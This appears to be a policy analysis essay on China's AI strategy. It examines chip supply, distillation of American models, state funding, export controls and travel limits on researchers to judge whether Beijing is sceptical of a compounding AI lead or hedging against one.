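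Liang told investors that the chip shortage also leaves China with less experienced researchers, because researchers learn by running experiments. He called the talent gap essentially a gap in computing power. This is one way an American lead could reinforce itself. But Liang also said that new AI staff are quick to train and that there is almost no difference in the quality of people.

He was probably exaggerating when he blamed every difference between Chinese and American AI on computing power. In the same meeting he said that the main gap in post-training was in high-quality human-labelled data, where the bottleneck was time and neither money nor chips would speed up the work much. He said American labs had started earlier, and Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. He expected the Chinese labs to solve most of the problem within another year.

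### How soon domestic chips could help

Liang told investors that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip, and put the overall gap in chips at "four times plus two years". He did not say which chips he was comparing or on what task. People in the industry told Asia Society at the World AI Conference in July that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind.

But Liang also said that Huawei's 950 supernode, which links many chips into one large computer, could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on performance and price. Both statements can be true, because Huawei can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. But that requires more chips, and Liang's main complaint was that Huawei could not make enough. He thought production might hold China back from 2026 through 2028, and was fairly optimistic that it would no longer do so in five years.

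Epoch AI, a research group, therefore compares Huawei and Nvidia by combining the performance of their chips with the number they produce. If Liang's ratio is right, Huawei would have to make four million chips to match a million of Nvidia's. Even if a new supernode performs well in a demonstration, China may not be able to build enough of them.

Software is the easier problem. Zhang reports that, according to the minutes, using DeepSeek's own programming tools on Huawei chips reduces performance by only 1% to 2%, and Liang expected to solve most remaining software problems within a year. Zhipu has successfully run GLM on a large cluster of Chinese chips, which supports Liang's view, at least for serving customers.

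Memory is a harder problem for Chinese chipmakers. An AI system first processes the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which needs very fast memory. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) quotes an expert, Zheng, who recommends using Chinese chips for the first step and foreign ones for the second. Zheng says a cluster of 9,000 Chinese and 1,000 foreign chips could then produce output of comparable quality. Zheng also thinks Chinese chips could catch up in memory within one to two years if manufacturers such as Changxin Memory Technologies learn to make good high-bandwidth memory.

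If Zheng is right, domestic chips will help labs serve customers before they help much with training. That would still benefit research, because a lab could move its foreign chips from serving users to running experiments. Designing better chips also takes time. Lin recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him what kind of model people would be using in three years, because a new chip took that long to bring out. He could not tell them, and now regrets not pushing them harder.

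Zhou writes that people in the industry generally think the hard limit on AI's growth worldwide has shifted from a lack of chips to a lack of electricity. One of Zhou's examples is OpenAI's decision to pause a large project in England, partly because power there is so expensive. For China, however, Yao counted electricity among the country's strengths and chip production among its main bottlenecks, much as Yang Jianlei did in his June essay. Plentiful electricity makes it easier for China to run four slow chips in place of one fast one, but the country still has to produce the additional chips.

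### Foreign chips and remote access

Chinese labs still want Nvidia's chips, and they need more than money to get them. Liang said his procurement staff would have done a wonderful job if they managed to spend 20 billion yuan this year, less than half of what DeepSeek had just raised. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese press report from June that large technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's B300 chips directly rather than through intermediaries, despite American export controls.

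Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Asia Society reports that China's frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation hardware, which labs access through partners abroad. To restrict this access, the American government has since 19 November 2026 required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

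The effect will depend on how many licences Washington grants and how well it enforces the rule. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. A lab that releases a model every twelve months instead of every six falls up to six months further behind before each release, even if the new model then catches up. Moonshot still needs foreign chips despite its efficiency. Its president, Zhang Yutong, said at Davos that the company knew it did not have "the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026).

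### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can save a follower much of the leader's work. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

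An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). The official's government was building a case for restrictions, and the developers have reason to emphasise their own work. In Gan's model, copying contributes 81% of a follower's progress, but this includes reading papers and hiring people, which would continue if distillation stopped. If copying contributes a similar share in reality, stopping distillation could still hurt Chinese labs badly.

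Distillation is a common technique. DeepSeek trains separate models to specialise in fields such as mathematics and programming, then uses them to teach a single general model. American companies also use Chinese models to train their own. According to Fortune, the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its model. This makes it hard to object to distillation in principle, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service place restrictions on using their models to build competitors.

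Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. A Chinese lab can ask a public version of Claude or GPT millions of questions, but it can't query a model that Anthropic or OpenAI uses only for its own research. If the American companies kept their best models internal for longer, Chinese labs would lose one of their quickest ways to catch up, while those models might be doing more and more of the American companies' research.

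## Whether the emphasis on diffusion is scepticism or a hedge

At an American think-tank event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the US lead in AI had not done more to destabilise relations with China. Krejsa said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard what American labs expected of AI, he would find even a tenuous US lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart, who reports the exchange, says the panel largely left the question unanswered. Rinehart's own answer is that Chinese policymakers care more about adopting AI than about AGI, but this does not explain why they do.

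### Four explanations

Beijing may doubt that a lead in AI compounds, and Kyle Chan makes the best case for this reading. He argues that Chinese policymakers are unsure how fast AI will improve and whether today's methods can reach AGI. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and AI Plus closely resembles the Internet Plus programme of 2015. "Nobody 'won' the internet," he writes. He also finds that people in China expect to catch up quickly even if Americans reach AGI first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke similarly say in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there, and that it is unclear whether the top leaders want AGI.

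Of these arguments, only the one about catching up is directly about compounding. A leader could think AGI is twenty years away and still expect whichever country builds it first to stay ahead. Chan's evidence on catching up comes from two speakers at the AGI-Next summit, Yao Shunyu of Tencent and Yang Qiang, neither of whom sets government policy. Yang pointed out that the internet began in America and China then built WeChat.

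A second possibility is that Beijing is hedging. Its leaders may think a lasting lead is possible but far from certain. They would then put most of their effort into things that are useful either way, such as factories, robots and domestic chips, and keep a few labs close enough to the frontier to speed up if they had to. Nobody in this debate defends the hedge at length, but it answers Krejsa's question well, because a rival's lead is easier to tolerate if you can still respond to it. The believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate of early 2025 makes part of the case, arguing that caution about AI doesn't show disbelief in AGI and that Chinese officials may play down competition to avoid alarming Washington.

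The same believer also makes the best case for a simpler explanation, that Beijing stresses what it can win because it is short of chips. Unlike some American companies, no Chinese company was building a cluster of 100,000 chips at the time. The believer replied, "If they had the chips, they'd build the clusters."

The Jamestown Foundation's analysis treats diffusion and AGI as "two inseparable pillars" of one strategy rather than as alternatives. It argues that spreading AI through the economy brings in money and helps keep the Party legitimate, while frontier breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreigners. Progress on each, in this view, makes the other easier.

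The explanations can overlap. In particular, the view that AGI and diffusion complement each other is mostly about how Beijing organises its policy. Leaders could run both as one programme whether or not they expected a lead in AI to compound.

### What each explanation predicts

The advocates spelled out only a few of the predictions in this table. The rest follow from the logic of each explanation.

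| | Scepticism | Hedge | Constraint | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State money for frontier training | Little; labs find their own | Enough to keep several labs near the frontier | Little now, much more once there are chips to buy | Steady, through the same programmes as adoption |
| Scarce chips | Go to whoever has paying users | Some set aside for training | Beijing takes every foreign chip it can get and pools them | Shared between training and serving users |
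| Open release and travel | Open release continues; only ordinary protection against leaks | Limits on the best models and the people who build them | Open release continues, as a cheap way to win users | Open release continues on the state's terms |
| Anthropic's Mythos model | A hacking threat to defend against | A warning about falling behind; China needs an equivalent | The same wish for an equivalent, but too few chips | An equivalent that also protects Chinese industry |
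| Recursive self-improvement (RSI) | One more software tool | Support for labs that try it, with safeguards | Welcome if it saves computing power | Part of using AI for science |

Official silence about RSI does little to distinguish scepticism from a hedge. Suppose a reader initially thinks the two are equally likely. Sceptical leaders would leave RSI out of a speech 95% of the time, because they don't think it matters. Hedging leaders might leave it out 90% of the time, because most speeches are about something else and they don't want to alert a rival. A speech that omits RSI should then raise the reader's probability of scepticism from 50% to just over 51%.

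Ten such speeches would raise it to 63% if each were independent evidence. But officials copy agreed wording from one another, so the true figure is probably much closer to 51%.

Actions can be stronger evidence than speeches. If hedging leaders had a 60% chance of restricting AI researchers' travel and sceptical leaders a 40% chance, news of a restriction would raise the probability that leaders are hedging from 50% to 60%. It would take seven or eight independent speeches to shift the probability as far in the other direction. These numbers are only illustrative, but this difference is why the tests below rely on money, chips and restrictions.

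### State money

In ChinaTalk's debate, the sceptic made the stronger argument about money. China's much-publicised AI "megaproject" had spent only about $300 million, on dozens of small research projects. The industry ministry had included AGI in a funding round, but that round also covered the metaverse, and the data centres it described would have just 1,024 chips each. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing later in 2025, also saw no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI.

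In October 2026 Wei Wei, an official at the industry ministry, said that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) had backed a batch of projects, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) ("Industry ministry: 60 billion yuan national AI fund has backed a batch of projects; over 6,600 AI companies"). The fund is about 30 times the size of the earlier megaproject. But Wei did not say which companies had received money or how much, as an investment column on Sina pointed out, so it is impossible to tell what share went to training frontier models.

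DeepSeek's second funding round better shows where the money for frontier AI comes from. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the state-owned phone company China Mobile contributed about 7.7% of the round. If the round came to 105.5 billion yuan, China Mobile paid about 8 billion yuan for roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek. Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each put in more than China Mobile. DeepSeek raised far more in this round than the national fund has for the whole industry, and most of the largest investors were private.

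State investment in a famous AI company would also be unsurprising under any of the four explanations. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a technology sector that now depends heavily on state-backed money. Some of this money is spread very thinly across industries. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised a trillion yuan over five years, about $28 billion a year, for robots, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-flying aircraft as well as AI models.

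Official support for listed AI companies has been friendly but limited. Zhipu took money from several state-led funds in March 2025, before its listing, and MiniMax's founder met Premier Li Qiang. But Zhipu turned to the stock market to fund its self-training programme. If the government expected the next few months of recursive self-improvement to decide the race, it probably would not have left Zhipu to depend on investors in Hong Kong.

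The state is funding some frontier AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders think the frontier is unimportant. But it is spending too little for an all-out push. The amounts are consistent with a modest hedge or the complement view, and also with a sceptical government that invests in any promising industry.

### Chips and data centres

In February 2026 Chan named three changes that would make him take seriously the idea that Beijing was racing to AGI: a rush to import American chips, central control of computing power, and a turn away from open source. By the end of the year China had moved somewhat towards the last two.

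Beijing's handling of chip imports is the strongest evidence against the idea that China emphasises applications because it is short of chips. Chan argues that a government sprinting towards AGI would have moved faster to let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible. Beijing instead tried to balance imports against the interests of Chinese chipmakers. The shortage is real, but some of it is Beijing's choice. The emphasis on applications is also older than the shortage, as Internet Plus and Xi's 2018 remarks to the Politburo show.

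ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that China gained over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips each. Companies and local governments had spread them across small data centres, many of them partly idle. If Beijing were held back only by a lack of chips, it should have pooled the ones China had. The believer could answer that it is hard to combine chips of different makes, in different cities and with different owners. That would explain a delay, but at the time nobody seemed to be trying to combine them.

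Beijing has since drafted a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres, Bloomberg reported in June 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission would link China's scattered facilities into a single grid by 2028, with China Mobile and China Telecom running most of it (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the chips.

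At $59 billion a year, this would be by far the largest state commitment to AI computing. It would still be less than Amazon's 2024 capital spending, which ChinaTalk puts at $77.8 billion, and American companies have greatly increased their spending since. The money also might not go to frontier training. A network of distant data centres works well for answering requests from millions of users, but a large training run needs chips that can exchange data very quickly, which is much easier when they are in one place.

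Beijing also wants central control to prevent wasteful building. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, one contributor explains that local governments had rushed to build data centres without checking whether they had the electricity or the customers. The plan's call for "orderly construction" lets Beijing decide where new ones go. Leaders would want to prevent this waste even if they were sceptical about AGI.

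In September China announced that it would quadruple its AI computing capacity by 2030, according to China Money Network's *China's Ambitious Plan to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030* (2026). If the starting point is 2026, that means growth of about 41% a year, far below the tenfold annual growth that Li Guangmi described for each leading AI company. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a government could give its best lab a fast-growing share of a slow-growing total. Still, 41% a year is the pace of a country building infrastructure, and it seems slow for one that expects a decisive contest before 2030.

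The 80% rule supports the same conclusion. Requiring Chinese chips makes the network weaker at first but secures a supply that Washington can't cut off. That trade-off makes sense if the contest lasts ten years, but not if it ends in two. Beijing's chip policy is therefore good evidence that its leaders expect a long contest, but weaker evidence about whether they think a lead would compound once AI became good enough at research.

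### Limits on models and people

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought Beijing's support for open source was unlikely to weaken soon, because foreign developers who build on Chinese models bring China influence and goodwill. Xi reaffirmed that support in July 2026. In DigiChina's forum on his speech, Kendra Schaefer saw a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for China to make other countries depend on its AI. That month, heads of Chinese labs told Asia Society they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

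But officials were already discussing limits, according to three people who knew about the talks and were cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The commerce ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and limiting who could fund start-ups. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system, in which developers could release basic tools after a simple filing but would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models private or within China.

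The rules the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October were much milder. They would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licences. Within a week, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

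So far the proposals look like the way China protects any industry in which it is strong. The ministry proposed controls on biotechnology and solar power in the same revision, and solar power has nothing to do with self-improving AI. The ministry also made licences for open-source exports simpler, although open release would be the most dangerous way to export China's best model if Beijing feared that the model could help a rival build a better one.

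Beijing has been stricter with people. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) ("Top AI experts may not travel abroad") reports that founders of promising AI start-ups, executives, and leading researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need permission from the central authorities to travel abroad, even for short private trips. In September the authorities extended this requirement to their spouses and children.

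More general exit rules took effect the same month. A Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), says they bar people whom officials consider a potential threat to technology security from leaving. An Associated Press report in ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), describes the rules more narrowly, as applying to people who engage in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security.

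China's efforts to keep AI researchers at home are probably the best evidence for a hedge. Researchers know unpublished methods, so a government that was hedging would want to keep them there even while their companies published older models. However, China had restricted some leading researchers for years. In April 2026 it also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Reuters describes these steps as part of a wider effort to keep Chinese AI in the country. A sceptical government could take the same steps just to stop foreign companies from buying up its talent.

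### Mythos and self-improving AI

Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, seems to have alarmed Beijing more than any argument about AGI. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, said China needed its own Mythos, though he would benefit from the alarm because 360 sells security to government bodies. Reuters later reported that Chinese companies were trying to build equivalents.

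The reaction is evidence against the strongest form of scepticism, in which it hardly matters who has the best model. A lead of a few months could do serious damage if whoever held it used it to break into Chinese power stations. But someone can fear a temporary lead without believing that leads compound. GLM-5.3 later beat a Mythos model on a security test, which might even reassure a sceptic.

Official statements about RSI have mainly concerned safety. TC260 warned that AI was starting to accelerate its own development, and Xi asked for safeguards against loss of control. Neither concluded that China must achieve RSI first. TC260's warning counts somewhat against scepticism, since the committee would be unlikely to worry about a process it considered impossible. The warning does not help distinguish a hedge from the complement view. People who fear losing control of an AI may also be less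 concerned about the lead it would give its owner over other countries.

Zhipu was also free to announce its self-training plan in public. If leaders regarded RSI as the key to lasting dominance, they might have wanted Zhipu to keep the plan quiet, or funded the work themselves. But they may have had little time to form a view on such a new topic.

### Whose belief it is

All four explanations treat Beijing as if it had a single view. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won its debate, but it also concluded that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists". Founders dreamed of AGI while officials wanted practical results and investors wavered.

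The policies of 2026 came from several parts of the state, each with its own job. The commerce ministry worries about technology leaving the country, so it proposed export controls. The National Development and Reform Commission plans infrastructure and wants customers for Chinese chips. The industry ministry has a fund to invest. TC260 writes standards about risk, and Qing Yuan warned in Qiushi about human survival. Together these policies look like a hedge, with some money for frontier work, more for infrastructure and a few precautions. But nobody may have designed them as a hedge, and each organisation may have done what it would have done about any important technology.

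Opinion within the system also shifts. At the annual meeting of China's legislature in 2023, some delegates called for a moonshot to reach AGI. A year later, most saw it as a distant goal with little connection to China's economic problems, according to a ChinaTalk account that Rinehart quotes. DeepSeek's success in 2025 and Mythos in 2026 may each have shifted opinion again.

The policy's stability depends partly on whether Xi chose it deliberately as a hedge. If he did, he presumably has some idea of what would make him abandon it. If the policy is the sum of several ministries' habits, it could last for years through inertia, or change within weeks if he became convinced that an American lead was about to become permanent. Xi's own view therefore matters much more than the average view in Beijing.

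### What would separate the explanations that remain

The evidence counts most against the idea that China emphasises diffusion because it lacks chips. A shortage affects what China can do, but it can't explain why Beijing held back imports or why it emphasised applications before the shortage. The reaction to Mythos and the restrictions on researchers also make it hard to argue that leaders think the frontier hardly matters. They could still be sceptical in a milder way, believing that the best models are valuable and worth protecting but that any lead will fade.

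The view that diffusion and AGI complement each other fits much of the evidence, partly because it rules out so little. Money for factories and money for frontier models both count in its favour. The view is weaker when chips are scarce, because a chip that is serving customers, as most of Alibaba's are, cannot train a model at the same time. If diffusion and AGI are really inseparable, officials would be likely to protect some capacity for training even when customers are waiting. The Jamestown analysis also predicted more prescriptive targets for computing power, the use of agents and what models can do. Beijing has since set a target for computing power, but none for AGI.

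Two future events would help show whether the government is mildly sceptical or hedging. The first is how China Mobile, which operates data centres and is now an investor in DeepSeek, uses its part of the new network. If Beijing ordered it to reserve a large block of chips for DeepSeek's training runs at a loss, that would be strong evidence of a hedge. The second is who gets Chinese chips once they become plentiful, which Liang Wenfeng expects within about five years. Sceptical leaders would let factories and cloud customers take most of them.

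The clearest test would come if a Chinese lab built a model that could do most of its researchers' work. Under the October proposals, the lab could probably apply for a licence to release the model openly. A government that expected any lead in AI to fade would have little reason to refuse, except on safety grounds, while one that had been hedging would keep the model in China and give the lab more chips.
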